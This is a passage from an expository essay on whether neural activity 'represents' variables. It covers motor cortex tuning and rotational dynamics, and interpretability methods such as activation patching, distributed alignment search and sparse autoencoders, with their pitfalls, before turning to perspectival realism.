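Here θ is the direction of movement, θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction, b₀ is its average rate, and c₁ is how far the rate rises above b₀ for movements in the preferred direction. If b₀ is 20 spikes per second, c₁ is 10 and θ₀ is 90°, the cell fires at 30 spikes per second for a movement at 90° and at 10 for a movement at 270°. Its rate alone does not identify the direction, because it fires at 25 for both 30° and 150°.

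The population vector resolves this ambiguity by combining many cells. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, whose length is the difference between the cell's current rate and its average rate. If the current rate is below average, the arrow points the opposite way. Suppose four cells prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each with a c₁ of 1, and the arm moves at 30°. Their rates differ from average by 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The arrows add up to (1.73, 1), which points at 30°. The population vector is therefore a linear decoder whose weights come from tuning curves.

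Cosine tuning is weaker evidence about a cell's function than it may seem. The formula can be written as b₀ + b₁ sin θ + b₂ cos θ, so any unit that adds two signals proportional to sin θ and cos θ will have a preferred direction, whatever its function. Georgopoulos and colleagues also noted that earlier experiments had linked motor cortex cells to muscular force, and that the relative influence of force and direction was still unknown.

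### Rotations during a reach

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues proposed that the motor cortex is a dynamical system whose neurons show tuning "only incidentally". They recorded from four monkeys making between 27 and 108 kinds of reach, and averaged each neuron's activity over repetitions of the same reach. They then reduced the population's activity to six principal components and fitted a linear rule:

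dx/dt = Mx

They required M to be skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions the rule becomes

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂,  dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², then changes at the rate −2ωx₁x₂ + 2ωx₁x₂ = 0, so the state circles the origin at a constant distance and at a speed set by ω. A skew-symmetric matrix can describe only rotations, so the team also fitted an unrestricted matrix and compared the two values of R². A ratio near 1 means rotations explain almost everything that a linear rule can.

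In this analysis, called jPCA, the plane with the strongest rotation captured 28% of the variance on average, and two or three planes together captured 50–70%. The neural state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even when the arm moved in opposite directions, and its starting point followed from the activity while the monkey prepared to move. The rotations were no faster for fast reaches. In one monkey, the strongest rotation turned at 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones. If neurons represented velocity, their activity should have unfolded faster when the arm moved faster.

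For comparison, Churchland and colleagues simulated neurons tuned to velocity, and others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population's activity rotated consistently. Their own model had two rotations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second, with amplitudes and phases that differed between reaches. Adding the two rotations reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Simulated neurons that mixed the rotations also reversed their preferred reaches partway through the movement, as many real neurons do.

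### Tuned neurons can rotate too

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, pointed out that real neurons lead or lag the movement by different amounts, with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds, while the simulated tuned neurons did not. When they gave 200 simulated cosine-tuned neurons similarly varied timing, jPCA found strong rotations.

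If two neurons have the same bell-shaped response but the second responds later, a plot of one's activity against the other's traces a loop, although neither neuron oscillates. The path moves out along the first neuron's axis, swings toward the second's, and returns to the origin. In larger populations, the principal components of time-shifted copies of one signal resemble sine waves of increasing frequency, so a plot of those components can show rotations that are not present in any individual neuron.

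To distinguish these rotations from those of a dynamical system, the team tested whether they depend on how activity is matched to reaches across the population. Suppose a dynamical system has two neurons with activity cos(ωt + φ) and sin(ωt + φ), where the phase φ depends on the reach. The state moves in a circle. If we replace the second neuron's activity with its activity from a reach whose phase is 90° ahead, it becomes sin(ωt + φ + 90°), which equals cos(ωt + φ). The two neurons are then identical, and the state moves back and forth along a line. In the tuned population, each neuron keeps its own lag whichever reach its activity comes from.

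Michaels and colleagues therefore shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron. Shuffling alone destroyed the rotations in both kinds of model, because it also changed the correlations between neurons. A program then swapped more pairs of reaches within each neuron until the covariances were 95% similar to the originals. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets that showed more rotation than the original dataset.

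| Population | R² of rotations relative to unrestricted rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons tuned to velocity, with lags | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Neurons tuned to several movement variables, with lags | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Model built from two rotations | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Monkey recordings | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

By the first measure, the velocity-tuned neurons resemble the monkey recordings slightly more than the two-rotation model does. By the p-values, the recordings resemble the dynamical models instead. This is good evidence against the simulated tuned populations, but not against every coding account. Tuned neurons whose lags varied from reach to reach might pass the test. Michaels and colleagues also acknowledge that a dynamical system could fail it if all its reaches shared the same phase. In the monkey recordings, the test generally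 needed more than 30 neurons and 8 kinds of reach to give a significant result.

### Recovering tuning from a recurrent network

The recurrent network in the table had 200 units. It received a target direction, waited for a go signal, and output the hand's horizontal and vertical velocity. Its units' preferred directions changed rapidly once the movement began, yet the population vector traced roughly the correct path for every reach. When Michaels and colleagues fitted each unit with a cosine model of velocity tuning, the average adjusted R² was 0.63, similar to published results from real neurons. The fits also produced a realistic range of lags, although the network contained no fixed lags. The team concluded that a coding model can decode well without revealing how a circuit works.

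The network's design makes some of these results less surprising. It received the target direction as two inputs, sin θ and cos θ, so the direct input to each unit already had the form b₁ sin θ + b₂ cos θ. It was trained to output velocity as a weighted sum of its activity, so an accurate linear decoder of velocity had to exist if training succeeded. The network shows that a population can carry direction and velocity without units that keep a preferred direction. But it can't show that a motor system could do without information about either, because the task provided direction as an input and required velocity as the output.

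### Sequences, waves and feedback

Rotations can also arise without any tuning. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed one of the 2012 datasets and found that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order in all 108 kinds of reach. They then simulated neurons that peaked one after another, 1 millisecond apart, with a random response size for each reach. At first, jPCA returned only noise, because it normally subtracts each neuron's average response across reaches, and this removed most of the shared sequence. After they delayed the whole sequence by 150 milliseconds in half the reaches, jPCA returned circles, but it did not do so when all the neurons peaked together.

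Lebedev and colleagues suspect that the shuffling by Michaels and colleagues also left some datasets in a form that jPCA handles badly. Rotations could then seem to depend on how activity was matched to reaches, even if the shuffling had only made the data unsuitable for jPCA. The activity of the simulated tuned neurons still rotated after the full procedure, which gives some reason to doubt this, but the monkey recordings might have responded differently. The sequence explanation is also uncertain, because the simulation needed variation that the real data may not contain. Churchland and colleagues aligned their recordings to the start of the movement, which should have removed simple delays in starting.

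If a sequence explains the rotations, a recurrent network could produce that sequence, as the timing networks of Zhou and colleagues did. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* instead attributes the rotations to waves of activity travelling through the neurons. Neither explanation requires neurons to represent velocity. The sequence result therefore weakens the inference from rotations to a particular mechanism, but does little to support the coding account.

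The rotations could also come from sensory feedback. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes networks that control a model arm and receive feedback from it. Rotations appeared in both the networks and the feedback, even when the networks had no recurrent connections. But *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* points out that an earlier network had reproduced the brief oscillation in motor cortex without feedback. Rotations alone therefore cannot show whether a population generates its own activity or follows its inputs.

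Timing rules out part of the feedback explanation. Churchland and colleagues analysed 200 milliseconds of activity, starting when preparatory activity gave way to movement-related activity, and the hand did not move for about the first 150. Feedback from the moving hand could therefore have affected only about the last quarter of that period, although inputs from other brain areas could have affected all of it.

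### Other areas and longer movements

Rotations do not appear throughout the motor system, as they should if jPCA produced them from almost any recording. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, found prominent rotations in the motor cortex during reaching but largely none in the supplementary motor area. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, found that the primary motor cortex does not show the same dynamics when monkeys grasp objects. These results make it less likely that the rotations are merely a product of the method, but they also make it harder to argue that the motor cortex produces movements in general through rotations in its activity.

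A stronger version of the dynamical account holds that the motor cortex needs almost no outside input once a prepared movement begins. Its activity r then follows dr/dt = h(r), so two movements that start from the same state must follow the same path. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, tested this with two people who had lost the use of their hands after spinal cord injuries. Electrodes recorded activity in their motor cortex while they tried to move a thumb or finger, and a decoder turned that activity into cursor movements. The team varied how far the cursor moved for a given signal. One participant took 0.43 seconds on average to reach the target at the high setting and 1.91 seconds at the low one.

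The short movements produced the familiar rotations. The long ones started from similar states, but after an initial burst, the speed at which the activity changed fell by about 93% and stayed low until the cursor arrived. Yin and colleagues infer that inputs from elsewhere sustained the activity. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the electrodes sampled only a small fraction of the neurons, and two states that look alike in those neurons may differ in the others.

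The steady activity also supports part of the coding account. During the long movements, the participants' neurons kept up a pattern of activity for as long as the participants intended to move, which Yin and colleagues call a "constant, stationary representation of intent". In this experiment, rotations describe the beginning of the movement, and coding describes the later part.

### What a working brain-computer interface proves

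In brain-computer interfaces such as this one, researchers have used decoders based on movement variables to let people and animals control cursors and robotic arms, and monkeys have fed themselves marshmallows this way. Taking this success as evidence that the neurons represent those variables, as the coding account claims, would rely on the decoder's dictum again.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2013), in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain*, gives a further reason for doubt: users improve with practice because their brains adapt to the decoder, even compensating for its biases. The electrodes also do not have to be placed exactly. Andrew Schwartz, whose laboratory trained the monkeys with the marshmallows, told a journalist that the laboratory's algorithm was "not exactly what is going on in the brain" and that the monkey's brain adapted toward it. Chirimuuta still thinks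 that such experiments can reveal principles that hold even after the brain adapts, such as whether the motor cortex spreads its code over many neurons.

Other explanations of successful decoding do not depend on adaptation. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* suggests that linear decoders may stay reliable because preferred directions are spread evenly over a large population, or because neurons that respond to mixtures of variables make each variable easier to read out. Decoders that draw on the dynamical account can also succeed in practice. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* describes decoders that include a model of how the activity evolves.

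### Why recovering the evidence did not settle the dispute

Chirimuuta later observed that both sides used the same argument. Each showed that its own model could produce the other side's central finding, and took this to mean that the other account was unnecessary, since one account seemed enough to explain the finding. Supporters of the dynamical account obtained tuning curves and a working population vector from a recurrent network. Defenders of the coding account replied that cosine-tuned neurons could produce rotations.

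That would be a good argument if only one side could make it. When both accounts predict a finding equally well, observing it should not change anyone's relative confidence in them. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(finding | dynamics) / P(finding | coding)

and the last fraction is 1. Recovering the other side's evidence brings the fraction closer to 1. It takes away the other side's advantage without creating a new one. The shuffling test was more useful because the competing models gave different results on it. But the probabilities in the formula belong to specific models, and either side can respond to a bad result by changing its model, for instance by letting the lags depend on the reach.

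The dispute is easier to assess when "the motor cortex represents direction" is divided into separate claims. Both sides accept that a decoder can recover direction from the population. The claim that each neuron keeps one preferred direction throughout a movement is poorly supported, since Churchland and colleagues report an average correlation of nearly zero between tuning during preparation and tuning during movement. The opposing claim that the motor cortex runs without outside input looks doubtful for long movements. The two sides still disagree about whether the area's function is to represent movements or to generate patterns, and no experiment described here tests that directly. Chirimuuta has used this disagreement to construct a dilemma for perspectival realism.

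### What changes in an artificial network

Researchers often study artificial recurrent networks because they cannot write down the brain's equations. As Vyas and colleagues explain, a network trained to reproduce recordings or perform the same task has equations that can stand in for the unknown ones. If the artificial network is itself the object of study, several obstacles disappear. Michaels and colleagues used the rule

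τ dx/dt = −x + Jr + Bu

where x holds the units' internal activations, r holds their firing rates, J holds the recurrent weights and B holds the input weights. A researcher can calculate Jr and Bu at every step, so there is no need to infer from rotations how much of the change comes from recurrence and how much from input. It is also possible to set J to zero and see whether the rotations survive. No unrecorded neurons can make two different states look the same. And if the weights are fixed, the network can't adapt to a decoder as a brain does, although a network still in training could adapt if the decoder's output affected its reward or its error.

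Even a complete record of the units leaves the problems that come from the analysis. Principal components of time-shifted signals resemble sine waves whether the signals come from neurons or from software. The researcher may have tested too few kinds of input, or may not have compared the result with a suitable alternative model. A variable can also be easy to decode simply because the designers supplied it as an input or trained the network to output it.

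Access to every weight might not settle which description to use, either. In the reaching network, three statements are true of the same weights: velocity is a weighted sum of the activity, most units lack a stable preferred direction, and the population's activity rotates. As with the cash register, researchers who choose different descriptions can still agree about everything the network will do.

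## Testing whether the variable is used and the answer unique

Decoders can find variables in activity that doesn't affect the output, such as the item count in the cash register or the latest input in unit 2 of the two-unit example. To test whether a network uses a variable, a researcher has to change the activity that seems to hold it and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. These interventions give stronger evidence than decoding, but their results also depend on the method. Some versions have given perfect scores to networks that cannot do the task.

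### Swapping activity between two inputs

An interchange intervention, or activation patching, uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on both, replaces part of the base run's activity with the same part from the source run, and lets the base run finish. If that part holds the claimed variable, the output should fit the source's value of that variable and the base's values of everything else.

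Suppose the base is the earlier basket, with three entries, a total of 5 and a register state of (0.6, 5.8). The source is a single item priced at 2, with a register state of (0.4, 2.2). Replacing the base's component along the total's direction with the source's changes the state to (−1.2, 3.4) and the display from 5 to 2. Replacing the component along the count's direction instead changes the state to (2.2, 4.6), but the display still shows 5. So the register uses the total but not the count. Replacing only the first unit's value gives a display of 4.88, which is neither basket's total.

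For a trained network, the prediction has to come from an explicit algorithm in which the claimed variable is one step. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

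and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks that both are 1. To test whether h₁ holds the first variable, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting the algorithm's first variable to 1 changes its answer to yes. Copying h₁ from the source makes the network's sum 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so its answer is still no. The swap has failed, although the network never makes a mistake on its task.

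Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. When the researcher swaps h₁, 15 of the 16 pairs match. The hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher instead swaps along axes rotated back by the same angle, all 16 pairs match.

### Searching for the right axes

Geiger and colleagues' method for finding such axes, distributed alignment search, has six steps:

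1. Write down an algorithm for the task and choose the variable to test.
2. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
3. Draw pairs of inputs and use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap.
4. Rotate the base and source states with a matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
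5. Adjust R by gradient descent until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
6. Measure the accuracy on new pairs.

With k = 1, the swap follows a single direction v of length 1, and the new state is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

*Interpretability at Scale* describes a variant that also learns how many dimensions to use; *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls it Boundless DAS.

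Geiger and colleagues first used the search on a small network that receives four objects and outputs true when the first two and the last two both match or both differ. For an algorithm that checks both for a match and then compares the results, the best rotation in the first layer reached 100% accuracy on the pairs used in the search, while the best score with individual units was 73%. An algorithm that instead stores the identity of the first object stayed close to the 50% expected by chance.

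A swap test can give a perfect score and still leave it unclear what a representation contains. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Swaps for the variable "the first word implies the second" scored 100%. But a second search within the same dimensions isolated the identity of a word with 98% accuracy, so the team concluded that BERT represented the two words there, not the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the first test could not distinguish these possibilities. In the equality network, the same search scored 51%, which suggests that this network does represent equality itself.

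### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed by using activity that has no role in the network's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0 · h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

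If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, their states differ by (4, 0, 4). Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units, adds the part of that difference along this direction, (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The base state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output exactly, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The swap picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit and changes the output through the second.

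Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives some milk to someone. The sentence stops before naming that person, and the model usually continues with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this to a signal for whether the repeated name, here John, comes first or second. Moving that signal into a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make the model choose "John".

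They searched for the signal in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, and in a feedforward layer that the earlier research had found to contribute little. This layer's output weights turn 3,072 units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the rest of the model. In the table, a shift of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one.

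| Activity swapped | Shift toward the wrong name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

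In the residual stream, the ignored part is whatever the three name-copying attention heads do not read. The three residual-stream swaps had broadly similar effects. In the feedforward layer, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part, and swapping the whole layer slightly favoured the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the search had created a signal in this layer instead of finding one.

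The inventors of distributed alignment search were among those who replied. Their paper, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), applies the same check to the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier of the input. Part of that unit's direction also consists of changes that do not affect the output, such as lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2. Without this part, the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the genuine carrier too. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in this small network, because rotating the axes can exchange the directions' roles. Wu and colleagues regard such cases as ordinary facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions.

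Wu and colleagues also regard an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. Makelov and colleagues defend the other measure, the shift in preference between the names, because several components often contribute to one signal. Three components that each shifted the preference by about half would together change the answer.

The strongest evidence for Makelov and colleagues comes from swapping the whole feedforward layer, which doesn't require dividing a direction into parts. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, while swapping one direction inside it weakened that answer by almost half. The direction therefore had an effect that the layer as a whole does not have on these inputs.

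### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison with the whole state into a general check. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each unit. To a first approximation, swapping the whole state changes the output by w · Δ, and swapping only along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ).

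Swapping along a learned direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state without isolating the variable any better. Suppose Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). The whole-state swap has an effect of 1, but swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21. The remaining direction has an effect of −0.21, so the two add up to 1. If w is (0, 1) instead, as in the dormant pathway case, the whole-state swap has no effect, while swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

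A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions. In one small language model judging film reviews, swapping along the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire final state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the search's goal, from maximizing the effect to matching the one the network itself produces, and most of the excess disappeared. The search may also have inflated the effect, though less, in Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream experiment, where the learned direction reached 140.7% and the whole state 123.6%. A direction they calculated from the attention heads' gradients, without training it on swaps, reached only 111.5%.

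### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Rotations can find only variables that lie along straight directions. The small networks of Csordás and colleagues, which stored a symbol's position in the strength of its vector, show that this can be too restrictive. A researcher could allow more flexible maps, as long as they are invertible, so that the network can continue from the altered state. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

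- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions allow the map to act as a lookup table. Since each input has its own state, the map can assign any coordinates to that state. After a swap, it can translate the new coordinates back into some state that produces the algorithm's answer. It can do this however the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues call the existence of such a map a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not show whether anyone could learn one from a limited number of examples.

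Their experiments show that researchers often can. On the equality task, accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer represents the two equalities there. Accuracy with flexible maps was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was also above 80% in a network with random weights.

They then tried sentences with two names, like those given to GPT-2, on language models of four sizes from the Pythia family. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps fitted the algorithm to all four, and the fit was perfect even before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. Its most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, while the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own.

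This last result makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. The dilemma in their title is that a narrow class of maps may miss a variable the network uses, while a broad class may find variables the network does not use. Nobody has a principled way to choose how broad the class should be. Researchers who fit decoders face the same choice, and interventions have not removed it.

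### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Even with strict criteria, a network may have more than one perfect explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for the explanations that fit.

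The team first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that made no errors, and for each one they listed every interpretation of its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activity. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. A single unit can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes "or" if the cutoff is 0.25 and "and" if it is 0.75.

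They also started from the algorithms and looked for groups of units where swaps worked. Both algorithms they tested achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the two fitted the network in 159 different ways in total. A researcher who had tested only one algorithm could therefore have reported a perfect result without learning that the other did equally well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also allows for several valid maps between a network and one algorithm.

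As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Many of the circuits may differ only in a connection that hardly matters. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over to such models, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears with scale should have to show why.

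Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that does so reliably. But someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses needs a reason to reject the others. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and they doubt that having one more unit is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation.

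### When the analysis chooses the variables

Interchange interventions test variables that a researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of candidates, called a dictionary, from the network's activity. It approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from the dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a direction, and its f is the direction's strength in the current state. Training rewards accurate approximations in which most of the strengths are zero. Researchers then look at the inputs for which a direction is active and give it a name, such as "mentions of Paris".

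Autoencoders trained from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on activity from one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. The autoencoders differed only in their starting weights but shared only 30% of their directions. The same problem appeared in three language models and several types of autoencoder, although some types were more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activity but not a complete list of the variables the model uses.

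Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement matters less than one would expect from the 30% figure. The directions that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the next word. The others had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of how the text was written. These unstable directions also tended to lie in the same regions of state space in every run, though the autoencoders used different axes for those regions. A claim that such a region carries some information could therefore still hold after a new random start, even though a claim about one of its directions would not.

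The size of the dictionary can also change which variables the analysis finds. Suppose a network represents "red" along one axis and "square" along another, so a red square gives the state (1, 1). Training commonly penalises the sum of the directions' strengths. With one direction for "red" and one for "square", the penalty for a red square is 1 + 1 = 2. A larger dictionary has room for a third direction, halfway between them, which can represent the same state with a single strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training would then favour a separate "red square" variable, and the "red" direction would no longer be active for red squares, even though the network had not changed.

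Directions may also be the wrong unit for a variable with many values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, studied how a language model breaks lines in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describes the mechanism both as a set of discrete features and as movement along a curve.

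A simple curve shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose the state moves along half a circle as the count goes from 0 to 150. An autoencoder with four directions might place them at counts of 0, 50, 100 and 150, each active for nearby counts. One with seven directions might place them 25 characters apart. The number of directions and the range of counts each one covers would depend on the autoencoder, but the curve would be the same.

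The geometric description also has limits. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to the activity that tracks the character count in one layer of a language model. The fit had an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 when the range extended to 300. Deleting the helix's directions had little effect on line breaking within the shorter range, where the helix fitted better, and caused larger errors on wider lines. A closer fit also did not guarantee better performance. Additional training on an ideal helix raised the R² to 0.93 but left an average error of 7.3 characters, while training on the task itself gave an R² of 0.73 and an error of 4.6.

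### How far the remedies help

Allowing only rotations or other linear maps avoids the 2025 theorem, but it doesn't prevent all false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A separate direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

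Suppose these two activities are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", and the model produces a plural verb when the second number is positive. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, swapping along the diagonal moves the state to (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". The test absurdly suggests that the model uses gender to select between "is" and "are". Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. Unlike the dormant unit in the copying network, the verb direction is active when the model runs normally.

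They found this false link between gender and number in a real language model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also proved that linear maps can always produce such a link if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar proof covers rotations, under stricter conditions. Restricting the maps is still worthwhile because it rules out lookup tables, but it can miss variables that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

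Testing on new conditions catches maps that have memorised their examples. In the 2025 experiments, flexible maps passed ordinary held-out tests on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Dormant pathways can still pass this stricter test. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their directions on new names, places and sentence templates, and the feedforward direction still had its effect. The false link between gender and number also held on new test sentences.

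Random networks provide a baseline for interventions, much as control tasks do for decoders. Flexible maps score perfectly even on untrained language models, so their perfect scores mean little. Rotations do better on this test, though not always. Geiger and colleagues found that a search for rotations could not beat chance in small random networks but could in very wide ones. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's feedforward layer with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect on the model's answers. A parasite feature would probably pass this test, because it depends on a direction that training created, such as the one for singular and plural verbs. An untrained network would score poorly, so the comparison would be falsely reassuring.

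The intervention can also put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures, which affect only activity that the rest of the network ignores, from those that activate hidden pathways. A researcher can look for the second kind by comparing the original states with those the swaps produce.

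Sutter and colleagues used this comparison to check a more plausible variable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, replacing its carry value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. These swaps worked well in Llama 3.1 8B, but the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In contrast, a model does seem to use the grammatical number of a subject, and for that variable the inputs already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb.

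They then deleted both directions from the addition model. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after deleting two random directions. This is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use the original two directions, but it is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

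## What agreement between analyses proves

When researchers study the cash register with both a decoder and its update rule, the results are consistent. The decoder recovers the total, and the eigenvalues of the update rule explain why the total is still there an hour later. This consistency does not clearly show that the register represents the total regardless of the method of analysis. The eigenvalue analysis makes no reference to a total, so it is not obvious that the two analyses agree about representation at all. Philosophers of science have asked what agreement between analyses could establish and how much it should raise confidence in a claim.

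### Truth within a perspective and across perspectives

Perspectival realists hold that scientists always make claims from some perspective, but that those claims can still be true of a world that does not depend on that perspective. *Perspectivism* (Massimi, 2017) presents this as a view about knowledge. What scientists can know depends on the instruments, models and methods of their time and place, but the facts do not.

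The view needs a notion of truth stronger than acceptance by people who share a perspective. Massimi proposed one in *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (2018), after considering a weaker notion on which a claim's truth conditions (the circumstances in which it would be true) depend on the perspective in which scientists make it. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Charting the Heraclitean Brain*, applies the weaker notion to the claim that neurons in the motor cortex code features of movement. The claim would be true within the coding perspective and false within the dynamical one. Massimi objects that if we can have only this kind of truth, we must accept that nature itself is unknowable.

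Her stronger notion adds that scientists must also be able to assess the claim from other perspectives. Each perspective is then both a context of use, which supplies standards such as accuracy and testability for scientists to judge their own claims, and a context of assessment, from which they judge claims that came from elsewhere. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* explains that Massimi needs both because a claim can meet every standard in its own perspective and still be false in another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all perspectives have to share the same standards, although what satisfies them can change. Newton and a modern particle physicist both want precision, but they would not accept the same measurement as precise. Without common standards, what counts as true could differ from one perspective to another.

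Massimi's example is the claim that water is a liquid with viscosity. In hydrodynamics, water is a continuous fluid, and its viscosity μ determines how strongly one layer drags on the next:

drag per unit area = μ × (change in speed / distance between layers)

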